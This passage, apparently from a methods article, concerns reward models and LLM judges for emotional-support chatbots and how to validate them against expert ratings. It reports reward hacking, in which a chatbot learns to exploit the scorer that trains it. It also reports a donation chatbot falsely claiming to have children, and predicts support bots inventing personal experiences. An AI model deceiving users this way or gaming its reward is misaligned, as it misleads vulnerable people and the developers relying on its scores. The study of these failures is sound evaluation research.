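The reward model's mistakes are a bigger concern. With four possible verdicts, it matched the annotators' verdict on 62% of replies, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. It detected 67% of the faulty analyses of the conversation, but only 43% of the wrong strategies and 30% of the wrong inferences about emotion. If those rates held during training, PEER would have received its half point for most of its wrong inferences about how a seeker felt.

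During training, PEER wrote four outputs for each prompt, and the ones that scored above the group's average became more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how far a chatbot can go in exploiting a scorer. Wang and colleagues set this penalty to zero. They did penalise repetition, by dividing the reward $r$ according to how similar the output was to the conversation so far ($s_h$) and to the other three outputs ($s_g$):

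$$\tilde{r} = \frac{r}{(1+\tau s_h)(1+\tau s_g)}$$

The factor $\tau$ is close to 0 for very short outputs and close to 1 for long ones. With $\tau = 1$, a reward of 3 falls to 1.04 for an output with similarities of 0.6 and 0.8, and to 1.65 for one with similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. The formula could also penalise good support, because a reflection restates what the seeker has just said and so will tend to resemble the conversation more than new advice does.

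PEER's scores improved on tests that did not use its reward model. On ESC-Eval's scenarios, its average rose from 74.0 after imitation training to 86.6 after reward training, and to 88.9 with the repetition penalty. But the untuned model that PEER started from scored 84.2, so much of the increase made up for what imitation training had lost. The gain was clearer on SAGE, a test with up to 20 turns that tracks a simulated seeker's emotion: 4.5% of PEER's conversations ended in failure, compared with 16.5% of the untuned model's. Human annotators also compared PEER with three other models on 200 cases, and Wang and colleagues describe its performance as "competitive".

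One example they single out for praise is less reassuring. A seeker feels lost amid changes in their life, and the supporter has sympathised twice without asking what has changed. PEER reasons that it is time to move toward action and suggests creating a routine. One example proves little, but here PEER gives advice before exploring the problem, even though its reward model checks whether it has correctly identified the stage of the conversation.

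*Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* uses a narrower reward, based only on strategy labels. The chatbot labels each part of its reply, for instance as a question or as reassurance, and gets a higher reward the closer its sequence of labels is to the human supporter's in ESConv. If the human asked a question and then gave reassurance, a chatbot that only asks a question gets half the reward. The text under each label doesn't affect the reward, so the chatbot could label a piece of advice "question" and still get the reward for a question.

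The developers trained two versions of the chatbot. All-in-One writes the whole reply at once, and One-by-One adds one strategy at a time. The developers used the outcomes of whole conversations for testing but not for training. In these tests, GPT-5 played the seeker and judged after each turn whether the seeker's distress had eased enough. Reward training raised the number of conversations that succeeded within ten turns from 42 to 45 out of 130 for All-in-One, and from 34 to 52 for One-by-One.

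The three professional annotators who ranked complete dialogues put the two versions in the opposite order, giving All-in-One an average rank of 1.66, where 1 is best, and One-by-One 2.00. A difference of seven successes could be due to chance, so this isn't firm evidence that GPT-5 was wrong. Still, a developer who chose between the two by success rate would have picked the one the annotators ranked lower. GPT-5 itself had no successes as the supporter, which makes it doubtful that the measure captures good support in general.

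### Rewarding the result of the conversation

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, did train on results. Their method relies on the idea that it is easier to see what a supporter should have written after reading how the seeker responded. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads a finished dialogue and replaces a weak message with a better one.
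2. A second model, trained on human dialogues, writes the rest of the conversation from that point.
3. A language model rates the new dialogue as a whole, after reading example dialogues with their ratings.
4. The chatbot learns from the old and new dialogues together.

For counselling, Hong and colleagues started from ESConv, where seekers had rated their distress before and after the chat. The reward comes only at the end of a dialogue, so the fourth step has to work out which messages deserve credit for it. It does so by learning to predict the final reward from every point in the conversation. If $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the next piece of text the chatbot writes and $s'$ the conversation after that, the value of $a$ is approximately

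$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the predicted final reward from the new position, $r$ is zero until the dialogue ends, and $\gamma$ slightly reduces the value of later rewards. A message that improves the seeker's prospects thus gets credit before the conversation ends.

The paper's main results come from a different task, in which the chatbot asks people to donate up to $2 to a children's charity. With simulated users, the trained chatbot collected $0.85 on average, compared with $0.40 for the best chatbot that used only prompting. With 15 real people, the figures were $0.57 and $0.51. Hong and colleagues point out that half of the simulated users were unfriendly or sceptical, which suited their chatbot's strengths. Still, the trained chatbot's lead fell from 45 cents with simulated users to 6 cents with real people, which is a good reason not to judge a trained support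 chatbot only by simulated seekers.

### What each kind of reward misses

A reward for the whole conversation can cover things that no single reply shows, such as whether the advice came at the right time. Its weakness is that one number has to provide feedback on every turn. Suppose that each of $T$ turns adds an independent amount to the final result, with variance $\sigma^2$. A developer who wants to know which of two replies is better in turn 3 has to compare results with a variance of

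$$\text{Var}(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_T) = T\sigma^2$$

A direct rating of turn 3 would have a variance of only $\sigma^2$. Without such ratings, the developer therefore needs about ten times as many ten-turn conversations for an equally precise answer. Real turns aren't independent, but the chatbot still gets credit for its poor replies when the conversation as a whole is good.

A reward for each reply avoids this problem but can be short-sighted. Suppose the seeker from the earlier example, who is avoiding his colleagues, wants to skip the team lunch. A judge gives a 4 to a reply agreeing that he can, and a 3 to one that gently asks what he is afraid would happen there. A chatbot trained on these scores will learn to agree. But if the question would have raised the scores of the next five replies from 4 to 4.5 each, it would have been the better choice, losing 1 point now and gaining 2.5 later.

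Simulating a few more turns, as AFlow does, can capture such a gain, but only if the judge's later scores reflect it. If the judge gives a 4 to every reply that kindly agrees with the user, a series of such replies will average 4 however many turns are simulated. Simulating more turns makes a turn-level reward less short-sighted, but it still isn't a judgement of the whole conversation.

Some developers combine the two. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, used a classifier to measure how positive each message sounded. One reward compares the chatbot's reply with all of the seeker's messages so far and favours a more positive reply, with a weight that grows during the conversation. At turn $T$ of at most $M$ turns, the weight is

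$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{M}\right)$$

In a ten-turn conversation, the reward for a cheerful reply rises from 0.99 in the first turn to 4.35 in the fifth and 5.85 in the tenth, which fits the idea of sympathising first and encouraging later. Another reward compares the reply's tone with that of the seeker's next message, so encouragement is rewarded less when the seeker's response is less positive.

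This is a sensible way to make a reward reflect how a conversation develops. But the classifier was only 66% accurate, and the first reward depends on how positive the supporter sounds rather than how much better the seeker feels.

### Observed and expected exploitation

To show that a chatbot exploits a scorer, researchers need to find that the score used in training rises while an independent judgement of the chatbot's replies gets worse. None of the results above shows this for emotional support. In the human comparisons, the chatbots usually did better than their rivals, but people rated them only after training.

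The repetition in PEER comes closest. Wang and colleagues observed that its replies became more and more repetitive in the later stages of training, so they added the repetition penalty. But their published scores don't show the problem clearly. Even without the penalty, PEER's diversity score rose from 62.6 before reward training to 67.9 after it. Repetition also doesn't prove that the scorer was wrong, because reward training tends to narrow a chatbot's replies to a few high-scoring ones and could do so even with a perfect scorer.

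The penalty on similar outputs may have lowered PEER's safety score, which was 96.3 without it and 91.6 with it. The reward had no separate item for safety. Crisis advice has to be much the same every time, so the penalty might discourage it, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

While asking for a donation, Hong and colleagues' chatbot told a user, "I have children of my own and it pains me to see them suffer." The reward counted only the money, so a false claim that raised money scored as well as a true one. The chatbot may have picked this up from the human persuaders in its training data, some of whom presumably did have children. Support chatbots face the same risk, because one of ESConv's eight strategies is for supporters to talk about their own experiences. A chatbot could claim to have been through a divorce, and a reward based on the seeker's distress would be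 higher if the claim comforted them.

Other kinds of exploitation are plausible but remain predictions. A chatbot might give long lists of suggestions if the rubric counts them and nothing limits the length of a reply. Zhou and colleagues warn that a chatbot rewarded for positive emotion could answer a distressed person with "Come on!" They added rewards for coherence to prevent this.

The most worrying prediction is that training would encourage avoidance, as in the case of the seeker and his colleagues, because neither judging single replies nor rewarding the seeker's final mood would reliably prevent it.

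## What must be shown before a scorer replaces experts?

Before relying on a scorer, a developer can check for most of the problems described so far by comparing its ratings with those of experts on suitable conversations. The steps below apply to both learned scorers and LLM judges. The first is to decide what the scores will be used for, because that determines which conversations to collect and which errors matter.

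### Fix the use first

| Use | What the scorer must get right | What to compare with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking chatbots | Its bias is about the same for every chatbot | The order of the chatbots' average scores |
| Rating single conversations | Each score is close to the experts' | The error on each conversation |
| Flagging harm | It misses very few harmful conversations | The share of harmful conversations it catches, and its false alarms |
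| Training a chatbot | It stays accurate while the chatbot learns to raise its score | Changes in both sets of scores after training |

Before testing the scorer, the developer should also write down which result would rule it out. Once the results are in, the developer can easily find a measure that looks good, such as ESC-RANK's 99% accuracy within one point.

A scorer's ability to flag harmful conversations must be tested on a separate sample. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a scorer that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain about 20 harmful ones. Even if the scorer caught all 20, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be about 14%. The developer therefore has to add known harmful conversations to measure how many the scorer misses, and keep a random sample to measure false alarms.

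### Collect conversations of realistic length

A scorer for full conversations needs to be tested on full conversations, because better single replies don't always make a better conversation. *ESC-Skills* reports a test in which the model Qwen3.6-Plus was given written instructions extracted from ESConv and a set of failed dialogues. By several measures, its replies came slightly closer to those of human supporters. But in whole conversations with 100 simulated seekers, the average emotion score fell from 66.4 to 61.1, and the number of failures rose from 14 to 19. The paper suggests that rigid instructions may have made the model less able to adapt as the seeker's feelings changed. After the instructions were revised, keeping only changes that had worked in simulated conversations, the score rose to 72.1.

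Some of the conversations should involve real seekers, since simulated ones tend to cooperate too readily. This is ethical only with informed consent, secure transcripts and a qualified person ready to step in. Existing transcripts are a safer source. *Mind Companion* (Kamber, Brogna and colleagues, 2026) used anonymized transcripts of 45 real therapy sessions to compare chatbots' replies with the therapists'. Such transcripts can't show how a client would have responded to the chatbot, but a complete session between two people is still good for testing a scorer. Where possible, seekers should also rate their own distress before and after the conversation, because the experts and the scorer may miss the same problems.

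### Have at least three experts rate the same conversations

The experts should rate independently, without knowing which chatbot took part or what score it received. Their agreement with each other limits how well any scorer can appear to do, and agreement among the three psychiatrists was low.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) recommend at least three raters. With only two, a developer learns which rater the scorer resembles more, but not whether it reflects a wider consensus. They found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough for their test, which is described below. The developer should draw the test conversations at random from normal use, and collect rare or extreme cases separately.

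### Hold out chatbots, role cards and lengths

ESC-RANK's random split put the same chatbots and role cards in both the training and test sets. A stricter split would keep several chatbots, preferably including the newest, out of training, along with some role cards and the longest conversations. The developer should report results separately for new chatbots, new problems and longer conversations. If a scorer does well on new problems but badly on new chatbots, it has probably learned to recognise the style of the familiar ones.

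An LLM judge has no training set of this kind, but test conversations can leak into its prompt in a similar way. If a developer revises the prompt after seeing how the judge rates certain conversations, or adds rated conversations to the prompt as examples, the developer has to keep those conversations out of the test.

### Three tests of the course of a conversation

Good overall agreement with experts doesn't show that a scorer responds to how a conversation develops. Three further proposed tests would check this by deliberately changing the course of a conversation and seeing whether the score changes as it should. No published study appears to have run all three on a scorer for emotional support.

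**Cut each conversation at 5, 10 and 20 turns.** The scorer rates all three versions. Experts do too, but each expert sees only one version of a conversation, so that knowing the ending can't influence a rating of the beginning. The ratings in this invented example are on a five-point scale:

| Conversation | Experts at 5, 10, 20 turns | Scorer at 5, 10, 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty advice, later repaired | 2.3, 2.9, 3.9 | 3.1, 3.2, 3.2 |
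| Warm replies that encourage avoidance | 3.8, 3.2, 2.1 | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 |
| Good support throughout | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0, 4.1, 4.1 |

After five turns, the scorer is fairly close to the experts. Between turns 5 and 20, the experts' ratings change by +1.6, −1.7 and +0.2, while the scorer's rise by 0.1 each time. Its final scores in effect reflect only the opening. Evidence against a scorer is therefore a change in its scores that is unrelated to the change in the experts' ratings. The test would also show whether experts agree when a judge rates long conversations lower, which was unclear for MindEval.

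A scorer might rate a conversation lower merely because the text breaks off. To keep the comparison fair, the 20-turn version should also be cut from a longer conversation, so that all three versions break off before the end.

To test whether a scorer responds to the order of the supporter's moves, researchers can take a conversation in which the supporter explores the problem before giving advice and move the advice to the front. They change the supporter's messages as little as possible, but adjust the seeker's replies so that the dialogue still makes sense. Experts then compare the two versions without knowing which is the original. Good helpers don't all follow one sequence, so only pairs in which the experts agree that the new order is worse should count.

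Suppose this leaves 50 pairs, and the scorer scores the original higher in 27 of them. That is 54%, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 67%, so the scorer may well be doing no better than chance. Even a higher percentage would need a control, because the scorer could be penalizing clumsy editing instead of the worse order. In the control pairs, an editor changes about as much text without making the order worse, for instance by swapping two suggestions that work equally well in either order. If the scorer marks down the edited versions in these pairs just as much, it has failed the test.

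One test of the scorer could take a good conversation of 20 turns and change a single reply near the end. In the changed reply, the supporter might suggest a beer to someone who mentioned being sober in turn 3, or overlook a hint of suicidal thoughts. A second version would have the same fault soon after the seeker's disclosure, and a third would have a harmless change of the same length. Any messages after the changed reply must still make sense, so it is simplest to put the late fault in the final reply.

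The scorer fails if it scores a fault late in a conversation the same as a harmless change, or if it penalises the fault much less when it comes late than when it comes early, and experts don't. Even a scorer that detects the fault can fail if it averages over twenty replies, so that the fault barely lowers the overall score. A scorer meant to flag harm should score such a conversation low enough to trigger human review.

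Unlike ordinary agreement studies, tests with planted faults still work if experts tend to overlook the fault, because the developer knows where it is.

### Compare the scorer with a left-out expert

An agreement figure such as 0.5 doesn't say whether the scorer could take an expert's place. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues gives a yes or no answer, in four steps:

1. Leave out one expert. For each conversation, check whether the scorer's rating or the left-out expert's is closer to the ratings of the remaining experts.
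2. Calculate the share of conversations in which the scorer is at least as close as the expert ($\rho^f$), and the share in which the expert is at least as close as the scorer ($\rho^h$). Ties count for both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the scorer's lower cost. If this holds with statistical significance, the scorer wins against that expert.
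4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The scorer passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the raters are experts. Suppose the scorer is closer in 36 of 100 conversations, the left-out expert is closer in 34, and they tie in 30. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.66 and $\rho^h$ is 0.64, so the expert's lead is −0.02. Allowing for chance, the true lead could be as high as about 0.12. That is below 0.2, so the scorer wins, before any correction for multiple tests. If the expert were closer in 42 conversations and the scorer in 28, the lead would be 0.14, which is within the allowance. But the true lead could be as high as 0.28, so the scorer would not win.

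In one of their datasets, on emotional support, four experts had rated chatbots' replies to queer young people on ten aspects. GPT-4o won against three of the four experts overall, but all six models tested failed on four aspects, often ones where the rating required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might pass, but the result is still a good reason to test each rubric item separately, as Calderon and colleagues recommend.

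The allowance of 0.2 is based on the cost of experts and doesn't account for the harm a mistake could do. Given enough conversations, a scorer can pass even if it is somewhat worse than every expert. That may be acceptable for comparing chatbots, but it is hard to defend for flagging harm. Calderon and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds when the stakes are high, and an allowance of at most 0.1 when agreement among the human raters is low.

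The test also favours cautious ratings. Suppose three experts give a conversation a 2, a 3 and a 4, and a flat scorer gives every conversation a 3. When the expert who gave the 2 or the 4 is left out, the scorer's 3 is closer to the remaining two ratings than that expert's was. When the expert who gave the 3 is left out, the two tie. Something similar happened with ratings of how faithful news summaries were. Human raters had given the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a weak model that also gave mostly top scores, was 87% of the time at least as close to the other raters as a human was, compared with about 45% for the other models. A developer should therefore run the same test on a scorer that always gives the most common rating. If that scorer also passes, passing is little evidence that the real scorer is good.

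The original test requires the same experts to rate many of the same conversations, which is hard to arrange with busy clinicians. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human ratings per item, from any experts. The test randomly replaces one rating per item with the scorer's, recalculates the agreement, and repeats this many times on resampled items. By default, the scorer passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth. If the experts' agreement is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so agreement may fall by 0.06, to 0.34.

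In simulations by Omar and colleagues, this version separated good raters from bad ones more reliably than the original, and about 100 items were often enough. They also tested it on real data, pairing 18 language models with 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in only 71 of 201 pairings. The result depended more on the task than on the model, so a pass on one task is weak evidence about how a model will do on another.

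Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1. The psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries, whose alpha was negative, would not qualify. The test also can't detect errors that the scorer shares with the experts, so it can't replace checks with planted faults or seekers' own reports.

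A model can also pass with all raters pooled but fail for some groups of raters. On one dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed on the pooled ratings, but only one of them passed in each of the 13 demographic groups. A developer whose experts come from different schools of therapy could run the test separately for each school, if each has at least three experts.

### Agreement on chatbots and on single conversations

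A scorer can rank chatbots correctly while misjudging many individual conversations. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for both. The study used 1,000 opening messages from people seeking help, each with one human reply and nine by language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

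All four judges inflated empathy scores by 0.58 to 0.82 points. But when Badawi and colleagues averaged the scores for each source of replies, the judges often ranked the sources much as the experts did. OpenAI's o4-mini had a consistency intraclass correlation of 0.95 with the experts on guidance (how well a reply offers structure and next steps).

The same judge was far less accurate on single replies. Its mean squared error for guidance was 1.114, and it scored 0.44 points too high on average. Subtracting the squared bias leaves

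$$\sqrt{1.114 - 0.44^2} \approx 0.96$$

so even after a correction for inflation, its scores typically differed from the experts' by about one point on a five-point scale. If these errors are independent, averaging 1,000 replies shrinks them to about 0.03 points. This judge could therefore rank systems on guidance but not decide whether a particular person had received any.

For safety, the same calculation gives o4-mini a smaller typical error of 0.69 points, but its correlation with the experts' averages was lower, at only 0.26. The experts' averages for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, so the models differed little, and a small bias for or against one of them could change their order. With only nine models, the correlation estimate is also very rough, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.70.

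When a study reports that a judge ranked systems correctly, the number of systems matters. Kamber and colleagues had eleven mental health professionals rate ten pairs of replies, each with one by a human therapist and one by GPT-5.2. On a seven-point scale, the professionals gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 and the therapists 3.52. An LLM judge gave them 6.65 and 4.47. The judge scored both higher than the professionals did but ranked them in the same order, and Kamber and colleagues conclude that it is reliable for relative comparisons.

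Ranking two sources correctly is weak evidence, because a random order would be right half the time. With five chatbots, a random order would be entirely right only once in 120 attempts. The two sources were also easy to tell apart, since GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words in the full set and the therapists' averaged 30. Kamber and colleagues acknowledge that length may have influenced the ratings. Ranking two good chatbots with similar styles would be a harder test.

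### Check every category

A scorer can also agree closely with experts on the main question while never using one of the categories. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated patients who pressed chatbot doctors for unnecessary scans or drugs over ten exchanges. Three LLM judges voted on whether the doctor had given in, refused well, refused badly or avoided the question. Two physicians independently classified 95 of the conversations.

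The panel agreed almost perfectly with the two physicians on whether the doctor had given in (kappas of 0.957 and 0.936). But the physicians put 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations in the category for avoiding the question, and the panel put none there. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the category for 7.4% of the conversations, but the other two never did, so the majority vote never selected it.

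Peng and colleagues point out that this didn't affect the study's main finding. But it would matter a great deal if the neglected category were "missed a sign of danger". A developer should therefore count how often each expert and each judge uses every category, before any voting. For a numerical scorer, the developer should check whether it ever gives the lowest scores. A panel that flags a conversation when any one judge flags it would miss fewer problems than a majority vote, but would raise more false alarms.

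### Correct the average

If a scorer is too generous but otherwise useful, a developer can correct its average score with a small number of expert ratings. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for this, with valid confidence intervals.

Suppose a scorer gives 2,000 conversations an average of 3.9. Experts rate a random 100 of them, and their ratings are on average 0.6 points below the scorer's ratings of the same 100. If $f$ stands for the scorer's ratings and $y$ for the experts', the corrected average is

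$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{2000}\sum_{j=1}^{2000} f_j - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}(f_i - y_i) = 3.9 - 0.6 = 3.3$$

The first part uses the large sample, and the second removes the bias. *PERRY* (2025), which reviews the method, notes that the correction keeps the estimate consistent even if the model is wrong. A consistent estimate approaches the experts' true average as the samples grow.

The interval depends on how much the ratings vary. Suppose the scorer's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the differences between scorer and experts have one of 0.85. The second figure is realistic, since the results of Badawi and colleagues imply the same value for GPT-4o's ratings of empathy. The standard error is then about

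$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{2000} + \frac{0.85^2}{100}} \approx 0.087$$

and the 95% interval is 3.3 ± 0.17, or about 3.13 to 3.47. (The formula treats the two samples as independent. They overlap by 100 conversations, but this makes little difference here.) The scorer's original 3.9 is far outside the interval.

Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 expert ratings. Scoring 200,000 conversations instead of 2,000 would leave the interval at ±0.17. Only more expert ratings, or a scorer whose errors vary less, would narrow it much. The method assumes that the 100 conversations are a random sample. If the experts rated only the conversations that looked interesting, the correction could be wrong. The correction also applies only to the average, so a conversation that the scorer rated 3.9 doesn't necessarily deserve a 3.3.

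### A bias that differs between chatbots

Applying the same correction to every chatbot's scores can leave the chatbots ranked in the wrong order. Suppose the 2,000 conversations came from two chatbots, 1,000 each, and the experts rated 50 from each.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's average | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Scorer's bias, from 50 expert ratings | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Average after subtracting 0.6 from both | 3.4 | 3.2 |
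| Average after each chatbot's own correction | 3.2 | 3.4 |

A scores higher than B both before correction and after a shared correction, but B scores higher when each has its own correction. A scorer might overrate A relative to B because A writes warmer or longer replies.

A difference of 0.4 points in bias is realistic. In the study by Kamber and colleagues, the judge overrated GPT-5.2 by 1.35 points and the therapists by 0.95. It still ranked them in the right order because the experts also rated GPT-5.2 higher. If the experts had put the therapists ahead by less than 0.4 points, the same biases would have reversed the order. *ESC-Skills* contains a small reversal of the kind in the table. When Qwen3.6-Plus received the final set of instructions, its average empathy rating from GPT-5.4 fell from 4.57 to 4.49, while its average from three human annotators rose from 4.41 to 4.44. These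 changes are small enough to be chance, but a developer who relied on the judge would have concluded that the instructions made the chatbot less empathetic.

Separate corrections need more expert ratings. With the same spread as before, the 95% interval for B's corrected lead of 0.2 runs from about −0.14 to +0.54. The expert ratings therefore remove the reason to think A is better, but they don't show that B is. Confirming a lead of 0.2 would take about 160 expert ratings per chatbot.

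### When to check again

A validation applies only to the version of the scorer and the kind of conversation that were tested. The developer should repeat the comparison with experts when the chatbot changes substantially, when the scorer's underlying model or prompt changes, or when the service reaches a new group of people seeking support. If the scorer is used as a reward model, the developer should repeat the comparison after every round of training, because the chatbot may have learned to exploit the scorer's errors.

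Rescoring a fixed set of old conversations costs almost nothing and shows whether the scorer has changed, for instance after a provider updated the model behind it. To find out whether the conversations have changed, experts have to rate a fresh random sample. With 100 ratings each time and the same spread as before, a developer could detect a shift in bias of about 0.24 points or more between two checks.

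### Does this cost as much as expert rating?

For a small enough set of conversations, having experts do the rating takes less time than validating a scorer. Suppose a full conversation takes 15 minutes to read and rate. Three experts rating 100 conversations provide 300 ratings. Cutting 40 conversations to three lengths, with two experts rating each version, adds 240. Testing reordering and planted faults with 50 pairs each adds another 200. The total is 740 ratings, or 185 hours at 15 minutes each. One expert would need 500 hours to rate 2,000 conversations but only 175 hours to rate 700, which is less than the validation takes.

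For a single study of a few hundred conversations, the objection is right, and the developer should hire the experts. The objection is also right about averages when the scorer is noisy. In the example above, if the experts' own ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the corrected average from 2,000 scored conversations and 100 expert ratings is about as precise as an average of 135 expert ratings alone, so the scorer saves roughly nine hours of an expert's time.

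A scorer saves more expert time if it is more accurate and is used repeatedly. If the differences between scorer and experts had a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.85, the same 100 expert ratings would be as informative as about 500 without the scorer. A developer who tests a new version every month would need the full validation only once, and each routine check would then take 25 hours of expert rating instead of 125. Scorers can also do work for which experts are too slow, such as rating thousands of replies during training or screening every conversation in a live service for human review. But the developer still needs some expert ratings to tell whether the standard deviation of a scorer's errors is closer to 0.4 or to 0.85.
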